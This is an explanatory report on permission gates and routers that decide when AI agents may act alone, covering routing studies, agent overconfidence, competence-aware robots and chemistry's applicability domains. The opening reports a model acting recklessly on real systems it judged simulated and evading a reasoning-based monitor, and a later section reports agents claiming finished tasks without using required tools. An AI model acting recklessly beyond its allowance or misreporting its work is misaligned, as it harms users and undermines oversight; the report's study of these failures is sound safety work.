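Unfamiliarity was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown single results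 from the run without the preceding context.

The evidence was therefore available during the run, but the agent's account of its situation was a poor source for it. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents that Anthropic, which built them, studied in depth. Checking before each exercise whether the machine could reach the internet would have been a more direct safeguard.

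## Does routing by past competence work on unfamiliar tasks?

The simplest permission gate either lets the agent act alone or hands the task to a person. A *router* is a gate with more options, sending each task to one of several models, agents or people. For example, a shop with a small, cheap model, a large, expensive one and a member of staff would want to send each refund request to the cheapest of the three that will handle it correctly. Many routers choose based on how each model did on similar past tasks, so they are a good test of whether models are similarly reliable on similar tasks. These routers work fairly well on familiar kinds of task, but on unfamiliar kinds they have often done no better than sending every task to the same model.

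### Looking up the nearest past tasks

*Nearest-neighbour routing* needs a record of how several models did on the same past tasks. The router turns the new task into an embedding and finds the k past tasks with the closest embeddings. For each model, it averages the successes and the costs over those k tasks. It then chooses the model with the highest

estimated success rate − λ × estimated cost

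The number λ converts dollars into successes. If a correct result is worth 20 cents to the shop, λ is 1/0.20, or 5.

Suppose the shop has tried two models on its past requests, and these are the five nearest to the laptop refund:

| Past request | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop refund, paid by card | Right | Right |
| Tablet refund, paid by card | Right | Right |
| Laptop exchange | Right | Right |
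| Camera refund, paid partly with a gift card | Wrong | Right |
| Laptop refund, item lost in the post | Wrong | Wrong |

The small model succeeded on 60% and the large one on 80%. If they cost $0.002 and $0.02 per request and λ is 5, the small model scores 0.59 and the large one 0.70, so the router picks the large one. If a correct result is worth only 5 cents, λ is 20 and the scores become 0.56 and 0.40, so the router picks the small one.

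A router can also have a person as a third option. If a wrong refund loses $2,000 and a review costs $10 and is always right, λ is 1/2,000 and the person scores 0.995. A model then needs an estimated success rate above 99.5%, the same threshold as for the permission gate. A model with five successes in five similar tasks would pass, even though its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. Even 100 successes in 100 similar tasks would only lower that limit to 3%. Routers can often ignore this uncertainty because they only have to rank the models correctly, whereas a gate depends on the success rate itself.

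The example also shows that neighbours can be a poor guide. Four of the five are close to the new request because they concern similar products, and only one involved a gift card. If the laptop refund is hard because of the split payment, the averages come mostly from requests without that difficulty.

### When a whole family of tasks is missing

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, measured how much this matters. They used two collections of prompts with recorded results and costs for every model. RouterBench has 34,771 prompts from seven benchmarks and covers 11 models, and SPROUT has 43,887 prompts from six benchmarks and covers 13 models. They call each benchmark a *family*. In the familiar condition, they tested routers on a random 30% of each family and used the rest as the record. In the unfamiliar condition, they removed each family from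 the record in turn and routed its prompts using the others.

In the familiar condition, 95.5% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT came from its own family, compared with about 30% expected from random selection. A much cruder rule, which picks the model with the best average on the prompt's family, was competitive with the nearest-neighbour router. Much of the router's success on familiar tasks therefore seems to come from recognizing which benchmark a prompt belongs to.

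The researchers also checked whether prompts with similar meanings are equally hard, measuring difficulty by the share of models that solved a prompt. They compared each prompt with its ten nearest neighbours from the same family and, where labels allowed, the same subject. On RouterBench, the average gap in difficulty was 0.246 for neighbours and 0.257 for random prompts from the same group, a reduction of only 4%. On SPROUT, the reduction was 25%. This is close to a direct test of whether reliability is similar on similar tasks, and on RouterBench, similarity in meaning barely predicts difficulty among prompts on the same subject.

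When a prompt's family was missing, most of its neighbours came from a single other family, which supplied on average 78.4% of them on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. The router's evidence therefore looked consistent even when it came from the wrong family. Torti and colleagues worked out afterwards which remaining family would have best predicted the differences between models. That family also supplied the most neighbours in only 7 of 91 combinations of missing family and cost setting on RouterBench, and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. Choosing a family at random would have picked the best one in about 15 and 16 combinations. These counts are rough because the same few families recur at every cost setting, but overall the family that supplied the most neighbours was about as good a guide as a random one.

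The table gives the scores on missing families. Each score is the average success minus the cost penalty, averaged over 13 values of λ from 0 to 500. At each value of λ, the "best single model" is the one that did best on the remaining families.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 nearest neighbours, semantic embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
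| The same, with neighbours limited to the same answer format | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Weighted families, semantic embedding | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| 100 nearest neighbours, hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted families, hidden state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

With an ordinary semantic embedding, nearest-neighbour routing did slightly worse than using no router. The "weighted families" method trains a classifier to estimate how much a prompt resembles each known family, then combines the families' average results in those proportions. It scored 0.7006 on RouterBench with the same embedding, so part of the problem was the neighbour rule, which did not capture useful information in the embedding.

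Torti and colleagues also replaced the semantic embedding with a *hidden state*, the internal numbers of a language model at the last word of the prompt, taken three-quarters of the way through the network. Unlike a semantic embedding, a hidden state comes from a model that is about to write an answer, so it may reflect what kind of answer the prompt needs. On RouterBench, the share of neighbours with the same answer format as the prompt (multiple-choice or free-form) rose from 76.4% to 99.9%. On SPROUT, it rose from 58.9% to 90.2%. Restricting the neighbours found with the semantic embedding to the right format recovered about nine-tenths of the improvement on RouterBench, but only about a quarter on SPROUT. The researchers have not identified what accounts for the rest.

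A permission gate could not count on all of this improvement, because some of it comes from better estimates of cost rather than success. On RouterBench, the hidden state mainly helped the router predict how much each answer would cost. When Torti and colleagues replaced only the cost estimates and kept the old success estimates, the score rose to 0.6965, most of the way to 0.7007. On SPROUT, better success estimates produced most of the gain.

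They also report that when they ignored cost, no router they tested beat the best single model on a missing family. This setting is closest to the laptop refund, where a few cents of computing hardly matter next to a $2,000 mistake. To beat the best model, a router has to find prompts on which that model fails and a weaker one succeeds. With only one recorded answer per model and prompt, some of those cases may be due to luck.

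Similarity can contain information about success on unfamiliar tasks even when it doesn't improve routing. If one model is the best choice everywhere, learning that it succeeds on 95% of one kind of task and 40% of another won't change a router's choice. A gate can use that information to decide whether a person should look. Hidden-state neighbours predicted success better than semantic ones on missing families, with 13.6% less squared error on RouterBench and 22.2% less on SPROUT. However, the models in both collections are old, and RouterBench's strongest is a version of GPT-4 from 2023.

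### Milder and harsher changes

In other tests, the loss has ranged from almost none to severe. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) presents SharedTrunkNet, a neural network that uses the hidden states of openly available models to predict which of several other models will answer correctly. Those other models can include closed ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose own hidden states users cannot see.

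For a mild change in tasks, routers were trained on 4,722 science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and tested on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. For a harsher change, all questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, were removed from the training data, and routers were tested on 1,225 of them.

*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) tests a router of the same name, which resembles the systems for scoring task demands. A separate model answers 16 questions about each request, such as how many steps of reasoning it needs and how many constraints the answer must satisfy. A second program learns from past results which of 20 small language models does best on requests with those properties. The researchers left out one of 15 datasets at a time, then a whole domain at a time, such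 as mathematics or code.

| Missing from the record | Router | Accuracy when it is included | Accuracy when it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences | Nearest neighbours | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| Humanities and social sciences | SharedTrunkNet | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearest neighbours | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | SharedTrunkNet | 44.3% | 32.9% |
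| One dataset at a time | SeLMRoute | 72.6% | 67.0% |
| One domain at a time | SeLMRoute | 72.6% | 65.7% |

Varshney and colleagues compared six routers, which lost between 0.4 and 5.7 points on humanities questions and between 6 and 26 points on Humanity's Last Exam. They describe SharedTrunkNet's loss of 0.74 points on the humanities as the smallest, but two others, including the nearest-neighbour router, lost less.

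The results differ partly because the tasks changed by different amounts. History and physics questions in MMLU-Pro have the same format and are meant for similar students. Humanity's Last Exam differs in difficulty and style as well as subject. Torti and colleagues likewise removed entire benchmarks, which often differ in answer format.

How much a wrong choice of model lowers accuracy also matters. Varshney and colleagues used the same pool of nine models for both tests. All nine answered correctly on 52.5% of the questions overall, so any model a router picked for those questions would be right. On the humanities questions, every router reached at least 81% even with a science-only record. A small loss there may show only that most of the models could answer most of the questions.

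The studies also use different baselines. Varshney and colleagues compare each router with the same router trained on a broader record. A router can come close to that baseline and still be less accurate than the best single model. Even on familiar questions from this pool, nearest-neighbour routing was 1.9 points less accurate than the best single model, though it cost less than always using the most expensive one. SeLMRoute beat the best fixed model on familiar datasets, by 72.6% to 69.2%, but fell below it when a dataset or domain was withheld from training. That last comparison slightly favours the fixed model, because Perifanis and colleagues chose it using results from all the datasets, including the withheld ones.

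The more relevant result for a gate is how well a router predicts whether a particular model will succeed. On Humanity's Last Exam, with no questions from that benchmark in the record, the nearest-neighbour router had an average AUROC of 0.54 and SharedTrunkNet 0.64, compared with 0.77 and 0.88 on the familiar mix of questions. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks probably inflated the scores on the mixed set, but 0.54 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

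SeLMRoute's results also weaken the case for describing tasks by their demands. In the studies of difficulty prediction, demand and rubric scores beat embeddings on new benchmarks. In SeLMRoute's tests, a large modern embedding did about as well as the paper's 16 questions when datasets were missing from the record (67.3% against 67.0%) and better when domains were missing (67.3% against 65.7%). If the record contains no mathematics, knowing that a request needs careful mathematical reasoning does not help route it.

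Perifanis and colleagues then let the router reject requests when the 16 answers for them were too uncertain, using a cut-off chosen on familiar data. On missing domains, this raised accuracy from 65.32% to 65.38%. Their explanation for the small gain is that a request's description can have low uncertainty even when the record contains no evidence of how the models perform on similar requests.

### Can an agent recognize a task it cannot do?

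If the record doesn't cover a new kind of task, the shop could ask the agent itself whether it can do the task. The easiest version of the question is whether the task is possible with the tools available. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built a benchmark to test whether agents can tell. They had three strong models attempt tasks from four existing benchmarks, noted which tools appeared in every successful run, and then removed those tools. In a hand-checked sample of 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks, 94.7% were truly impossible.

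Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and stop if it was not. The best, GPT-5.5, wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average, and the worst, the small Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. Error rates were highest on the simulated customer-service tasks, ranging from 25% to 99%, with six of the nine models wrongly continuing more than three-quarters of the time.

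Agents that were good at completing tasks were not necessarily good at recognizing impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks but continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones. Cheng and colleagues also examined 100 cases that counted as completed even though an essential tool was missing. In 91 of them, the agent gave a final answer without using any of the required tools, possibly because it had memorized the answer from public data. A refund agent that did this might tell a customer that their money was on its way when no payment had been made.

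When one model planned the task and another carried it out, the rate of wrongly continuing fell to between 2.6% and 19.6%. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers suggest that the planner has to list the tools a task needs before the other model uses any, which reveals when one is missing. These rates measure only one kind of error. A planner that always stopped would score 0%, so a shop would also have to check how often its planner rejects requests that the agent could have handled.

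The laptop refund is a harder case because the agent has the order history and payment tools it needs but may not use them correctly.

### Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied this question in coding agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, they asked a second copy of each model to estimate the probability of success before, during and after the attempt. Before the attempt, this copy could read the code but not run or change it.

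| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a gate with a 70% threshold would have let most failures through.

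Estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, even though the second copy had less information. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but it appeared in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the second copy gave an early estimate of 45% and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing the finished code, it raised the estimate to 82%, and the code failed. Checking during the run was no more useful. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of runs, but by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed.

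In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so polling several models would not have solved the problem.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. For GPT, it lowered both equally. A simple statistical correction, which rescales the estimates to match past results, worked much better for GPT. This corrects the average confidence but does not improve the ranking of tasks, so a gate would mostly receive the same estimate for every task, about a one-in-three chance of success.

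Such a correction may also fail to carry over to harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports models' estimates of their chance of success before they started command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average estimate was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 too high for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, every model lowered its estimates, but by less than its success rate fell, so the gap grew by 2 to 3 points. An adjustment fitted to the easier tasks would therefore have been slightly too small. Training may reduce the overconfidence itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found overconfidence in every model it tested on 1,140 short programming tasks. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

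*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found better ranking in two small agents on simulated household tasks. Before any special training, the confidence they reported in their first few steps separated easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.83. It was poor at predicting which attempt at the same task would fail, with scores of 0.61 and 0.46, but that matters little for a gate that decides in advance. The contrast with 0.53 to 0.64 on SWE-bench Pro may mean that household tasks differ more visibly in difficulty than coding tasks do. A shop could find out whether refund requests are more like household tasks or coding tasks by logging its agent's estimates alongside the results.

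### How people extrapolate from past answers

The person who grants permissions often relies on intuition about what an agent's past work implies. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made an early attempt to measure this intuition in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

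People saw no connection between most random pairs of questions and did not change their minds. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict, with an AUROC of 0.81. The model predicted that a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change someone's mind (46% against 32%). This is reasonable if people think failing an easy question is more informative than passing it.

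Vafa and colleagues used the same model to simulate how well people's expectations would match the results of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for someone willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence. It ranked worst for someone who required 99%, because its good answers led people to expect too much elsewhere. Scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model, and all eight models are now obsolete.

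The argument behind the result does not depend on those models. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second, strictly more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve hard calculus problems may trust it with all mathematics, including single-variable calculus, which it always gets wrong, and end up with more errors than a user of the first model. Similarly, a user who sees a refund agent handle a complicated international return might wrongly trust it with a simple gift-card refund.

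The examples of real failures include pairs of tasks that nearly anyone would call similar. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which position each player held after a series of swaps in a football match, then failed on an almost identically worded puzzle. In another pair, it worked out an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong.

More recent work suggests that people still find this difficult. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that newcomers using AI agents worked out what an agent could do mostly by trial and error, and that what they learned stayed tied to the particular task. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues, without experimental results, that human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over between tasks are badly wrong because current models lack some of the abilities behind human performance.

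People may do better when they judge the task instead of the model. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments and rated their own confidence, the difficulty of each question and whether the outcome was predictable. None of these ratings tracked the models' accuracy, but human experts' ratings of difficulty and predictability did. If the same holds for refunds, a shop would learn more by asking experienced staff how tricky a gift-card refund is than by asking the agent, or asking staff to guess from the agent's last 300 successes.

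## How does a competence-aware system learn when to act alone?

Each time people approve or refuse an agent's action, they show whether they think it can handle that task. A *competence-aware system* is a robot or other machine that learns from these reactions how much autonomy to use in each situation. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design for delivery robots and self-driving cars. The system pools reactions from situations that have the same description in its planning program, so the quality of its decisions depends on whether those situations are really alike. Later work by the same group lets the system detect and correct cases where it has pooled situations that are not alike.

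### Choosing an action and a level of autonomy together

The system plans with three models. The *domain model* describes the world as a set of states, such as "at a closed door". For each state, it gives the available actions, the cost of each action, and the chance that the action leads to each possible next state. The planner looks for the lowest-cost way from a starting state to a goal.

The *autonomy model* lists the levels of autonomy and specifies which ones the system may use in each state. The main examples have four levels:

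- No autonomy: a person performs the action.
- Verified autonomy: the system asks for approval before it acts.
- Supervised autonomy: the system acts while a person watches, ready to take over.
- Unsupervised autonomy: the system acts alone.

Designers can rule out a level permanently, for instance because of a law, or only until the system has gained experience.

The *feedback model* predicts whether the person will approve or disapprove a request, override a supervised action, or do nothing. It also includes a penalty for using the person's time and predicts what happens when they take over.

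The planner chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. When it evaluates asking for approval first, it weights the action's outcome by the chance of approval and the robot staying where it was by the chance of refusal. It may pick a longer route if the shorter one would probably require help.

### A delivery robot at a door

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door. We can borrow penalties from a driving simulation in Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), *Competence-Aware Systems*. The penalty is 10 points if the person takes control, 2 if they answer a request and 1 if they supervise. A refusal adds 3 points and an override adds 10. Assume that the person opens the door after a refusal.

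| Chance that the person lets the robot proceed | Person opens the door | Robot asks first | Robot acts under supervision | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 14.35 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 8.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 95% | 10 | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0 |

At first the robot is allowed only to ask for approval or leave the door to the person. With no experience it estimates a 50% chance of approval, so asking is the better choice. If we estimate the chance of refusal after n approvals in a row as 1/(n + 2), the chance of approval rises to 95% after 18 approvals. (The researchers used more flexible statistical models.) Supervision would now be better than asking, but the robot is not yet allowed to use it.

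Under a rule called *gated exploration*, the robot needs the person's permission to add a level, and it can move only one level at a time. If the person agrees and then has no reason to override, the robot can later ask to open such doors alone. If the person refuses nearly every time, the robot's best choice is to leave the door to the person or take another route.

Acting alone carries no penalty in the table because the planner counts only failures that its domain model predicts. A self-driving car's model might include collisions with oncoming traffic. But if a delivery robot's model wrongly implies that it can open heavy doors, only the person's refusals will keep it from trying to open them alone.

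Basich and colleagues define the system's *competence* at an action in a given state as the optimal level of autonomy if the system knew exactly how the person would react. Competence therefore depends on both the person and the machine. If the person wrongly believes that the robot will break glass doors, its competence at opening them is "no autonomy", however well it could do so. A record of approvals therefore differs from a reliability record, and is only as accurate as the person's judgement.

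### What the convergence result assumes

Basich and colleagues prove that the system will eventually use the most efficient level in every state, whatever reactions it predicts at the start. The proof assumes that the system keeps trying every action in every state and that the person nearly always gives the same answer to the same question. It also assumes that the person's reactions follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation, and that the person is willing to permit every level between the starting one and the most efficient one.

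Assuming fixed probabilities for a person's reactions leaves out the possibility that the person gradually comes to trust the machine. The researchers reply that these reactions should stabilize once the person has seen enough of the machine's work, provided that its abilities stay the same. They might never stabilize at a company that replaces its agent's language model every few months.

The result also does not establish how much autonomy the system ends up with. If its states leave out important details, it can converge on asking for help almost everywhere.

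### Simulated deliveries and driving

In the first experiments, a simulated robot delivered packages around a campus with crosswalks and doors. The doors came in three colours, and the colours the robot was allowed to open varied by building. The researchers measured *level-optimality*, the share of states in which the system uses the best level given the simulated person's true reactions. The table shows how the robot's choices changed as it repeated one delivery.

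| Share of actions in which | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Robot asks first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts under supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 reactions from the simulated person, level-optimality was almost 100% in the states the robot could still reach. It stayed at about 90% across all states because the robot had stopped visiting most of them. When the deliveries varied at random, level-optimality came close to 100% across the whole campus by episode 450, with about 375 reactions.

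In a driving test, a car had to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. It reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 reactions. It had rarely or never visited the remaining states.

Basich and colleagues later simulated a car finding its way around a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. They varied how consistent the simulated person was, from 80% to 100%. The car reached full level-optimality in all reachable states every time, but needed about twice as many reactions from the 80% consistent person.

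These results show that the method can learn a person's rules in a small simulated world, but not that the rules are right, because level-optimality measures agreement with the simulated person rather than safety or success. In the later driving tests, the best level was always either full human control or full autonomy, so those tests don't show whether the system can recognize situations where permanent supervision is best.

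### When different doors share a record

A person can't review every door under every condition, so the system has to pool experience. It combines reactions from states with the same features, and its statistical model can extend them to states with similar features. The designers decide how widely experience is shared. In the first driving test, they had decided in advance that an oncoming car's distance mattered and the road's location did not. Approval to edge out when an oncoming car was far away therefore had no effect on predictions for other distances, but what the car learned on one single-lane road carried over to others.

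Pooling goes wrong if the description omits something important. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open doors by pushing but not by pulling. If its description of a door doesn't include this difference, a person who approves every push door and refuses every pull door will seem to answer at random.

If the two types are equally common, the robot's estimated chance of approval stays near 50%. Using the first table, asking has an average cost of 8.5 points per door. A robot that could tell the doors apart would open the push doors alone and leave the pull doors to the person, for an average of 5 points.

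### Using disagreement to find a missing feature

Robots often record more features than their planners use, because each added feature multiplies the number of states. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) proposed using inconsistent feedback to decide which unused features to add. If a person approves half of all requests to open a closed door, the robot may be missing a feature such as the door's weight. After adding weight, it might find that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one.

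The group later named the method *iterative state-space refinement*. It works as follows:

1. The program looks for a state and action for which it can't predict any one reaction with high confidence. It ignores cases with too little feedback. The first version required at least 30 visits.
2. It sets aside a quarter of all past feedback for testing.
3. It ranks the unused features by how closely they track the person's reactions in the inconsistent state.
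4. For each leading candidate, it trains a new feedback model that includes the feature.
5. It tests these models on the feedback it set aside and selects the best one. It adds the feature only if the new model predicts reactions clearly better than the current one.
6. It splits the affected states by the new feature, sorts the old feedback into the new states and plans again.

The robot can sort old feedback by a newly relevant feature only if it was already recording that feature. To use this method, a shop would have to log more about each refund than its permission gate currently uses.

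Refinement uses the person's reactions to find which features matter when comparing tasks, which partly answers Goodman's question of "similar in what respect?" In Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, a campus robot began with only two features, the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open or closed. Over 200 random deliveries, it added the features it needed: the size of doors, whether it could push them open, the visibility at crosswalks and the time of day. The simulated person also considered pedestrian traffic, which the robot could not measure, but the time of day served as a substitute.

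The researchers had made the task harder by matching door colour to door size in one building. The robot still picked size, presumably because colour and size did not match in other buildings. If they had matched everywhere, the robot could not have used the feedback to distinguish them.

The refined robot reached roughly 100% level-optimality across all states, while a robot without refinement stayed near 93%. The gap looks small because most states contained no obstacle and the robot could already act alone in them. The benefit is clearer in the number of requests and overrides, which had begun to level off for the refined robot by the last delivery but kept growing at a constant rate for the other.

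The researchers also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its shortest route went through a pull door, so it had to ask for help. After adding door type to its description, it went through a push door but then tried a nearby pull door, because it had not yet established whether the problem was pull doors in general or only the first one. After another refusal, it took a longer route that used only push doors. This shows that the method can run on a real robot, but three routes are too few to estimate how often it works.

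### What the termination guarantee covers

Basich and colleagues prove that refinement eventually leaves no state with unpredictable feedback. The proof mainly assumes that the robot records every feature the person uses. It also assumes that the person is consistent and that the robot keeps receiving feedback on every action in every state. The guarantee would not apply if, for example, a person refused to let the robot cross black ice that its sensors can't detect.

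Even if a system records a feature, it can't learn whether that feature matters unless the feature varies. In the 2020 experiments, the robot that repeated a single delivery used only one crosswalk and never discovered that visibility mattered at crosswalks. Likewise, none of the shop's 300 refunds involved shipping abroad, so the shop can't tell from its record whether shipping abroad makes a refund harder.

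A feature that predicts the person's reactions may also be unrelated to success. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich and colleagues describe a driver who overrides a car that is waiting safely because another vehicle is waiting behind it. Refinement would separate roads with and without a vehicle behind, even if the car handled both equally well. It would not add a feature that made the car fail if the driver ignored that feature.

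The same paper analyses overrides by two safety drivers in a real prototype car. The researchers measured how three kinds of override correlated with 11 features that the car's planner used. The strongest correlation was 0.40 for one driver and 0.55 for the other, and some features correlated positively with overrides for one driver but negatively for the other. The researchers conclude that even experts struggle to list all the relevant features in advance. This is plausible, although a combination of features could still predict the overrides well even if each feature correlates only weakly with them. All feedback in the paper's learning experiments came from simulated people.

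### More than one reviewer

The original design assumes one operator whose behaviour doesn't change. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) adds the operator's condition to the state, such as whether they are busy or have a poor connection. The same request then counts towards different records depending on whether an expert or a beginner reviews it.

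In a simulation, a drone had to photograph four places with help from an operator who was sometimes busy. The new system reached 100% level-optimality, against 78% for the original, which pooled the operator's reactions whether the operator was available or busy. The researchers also compared the two designs with knowledge of how the operator would react built in. The new one scored lower on the task itself (213 points against 260) but used less of the operator's time (24 points against 144), so its overall score was higher. It needs information about the operator's condition at every step, and while a shop can easily tell whether a reviewer is busy, it can't easily tell whether they are tired.

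### What approvals cannot reveal

All of these experiments used short lists of features. Three door sizes, two ways of opening and 24 hours of the day already make 144 kinds of door, and collecting 30 reactions to each would take 4,320 in total. A statistical model can need fewer if it shares experience between kinds of door, but this again means assuming that they are alike. Refund requests arrive as free text, so a shop would first have to choose features such as payment method, destination and price.

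Feedback can also be consistent but worthless, as when a reviewer approves everything without reading it. A competence-aware system would request more and more autonomy from this reviewer, and refinement would correct nothing because the approvals are consistent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which classifies agents by the role of their user, lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents that mostly work alone.

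The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the person understands the machine well enough to stop any action it can't perform. A shop that made the same assumption would take for granted much of what the permission gate is meant to test. The timing of feedback can also mislead. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a dissertation on these systems, points out that the basic design treats each reaction as a response to the current action, while people may be reacting to what they expect the machine to do next. It proposes a way to learn from such early reactions.

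Other researchers have machines assess their own ability instead, as in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024). *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) presents one such system, which predicted its own success on new simulated household tasks with an AUROC of 0.93 after five practice episodes. Practice episodes are easy to run in a simulation, but practicing on real refunds could be expensive.

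Refinement is better at correcting too little autonomy than too much. A missing feature that affects half of all cases makes the feedback look random, which prompts the program to search for a cause, but the feedback looks consistent if the feature affects only a few cases. In the later driving simulations, the simulated person allowed full autonomy once the estimated chance of an override fell below 15% in one test and 5% in the other. With the 15% limit, a car could be allowed to act alone in a pooled state even if the person would have overridden it in a tenth of cases. That simulation had no overrides at the highest level, so the car would then receive no feedback to reveal the mistake.

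The shop's gift-card refunds, which were rare but often went wrong, would go unnoticed in this way. Even a reviewer who caught every error would refuse only 4 requests in 1,000, which is easy to mistake for noise. The agent could earn permission to handle all refunds alone, and when the holiday promotion made gift-card refunds common, only random audits would reveal the change.

Whether the agent may issue the laptop refund alone depends on how the system describes requests. If the description includes split payments and foreign shipping, this request is a new state, and the agent would have to ask first unless the designers let permission carry over from similar states. If the description includes neither, the request has the same record as ordinary laptop refunds, and the agent may issue the $2,000 alone.

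## How have similarity gates worked in chemistry, aviation and robotics?

Chemists, aviation engineers and roboticists also have to decide when to trust a model on a case unlike its past ones. Chemists have used similarity gates for more than twenty years, and on average the gates help. In a recent test on aircraft landing, a check for unfamiliar images was hardly better at finding errors than rejecting images at random. In robotics, a detector that monitored a robot's planned movements did far better in unfamiliar conditions than detectors that compared the robot's surroundings with past ones.

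### Defining where a chemical model applies

Testing a chemical for toxicity is slow and expensive, so regulators sometimes accept a prediction based on the chemical's structure. The models that make these predictions, called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), learn from a training set of molecules with measured properties. The training set plays a similar role to an agent's reliability record.

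The OECD (2004), an intergovernmental organisation, published five principles for validating the QSARs that regulators use. One is that a model should come with "a defined domain of applicability". The *applicability domain* is the range of molecules for which the model's predictions have a given reliability. In an explanatory note, the OECD says that these models simplify chemistry, so each is reliable only for certain structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action.

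The principle doesn't specify how to draw the boundary, but many chemists base it on similarity to the training set. A program turns each molecule into a *fingerprint*, a row of ones and zeros that records which small arrangements of atoms the molecule contains. The *Tanimoto similarity* of two molecules is the number of positions where both fingerprints have a one, divided by the number where at least one of them does. If one fingerprint has 40 ones, another has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5.

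*Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR*, which compares models that predict odours, uses molecular fingerprints with 2,048 positions. A molecule is outside the domain if its similarity to every training molecule is below 0.5. A second check measures the molecule's distance from the training set in the model's own features, and the molecule has to pass both checks to be inside the domain.

### Do models make fewer errors on familiar molecules?

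Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, tested whether a molecule's similarity to the training molecules indicates how accurately a model will predict its activity. They withheld some molecules from each of 20 collections and predicted their activity from the rest. A withheld molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule was a good predictor of the size of the error, and so was the number of training molecules above a chosen level of similarity to it. This was true for every type of model and molecular description they tried.

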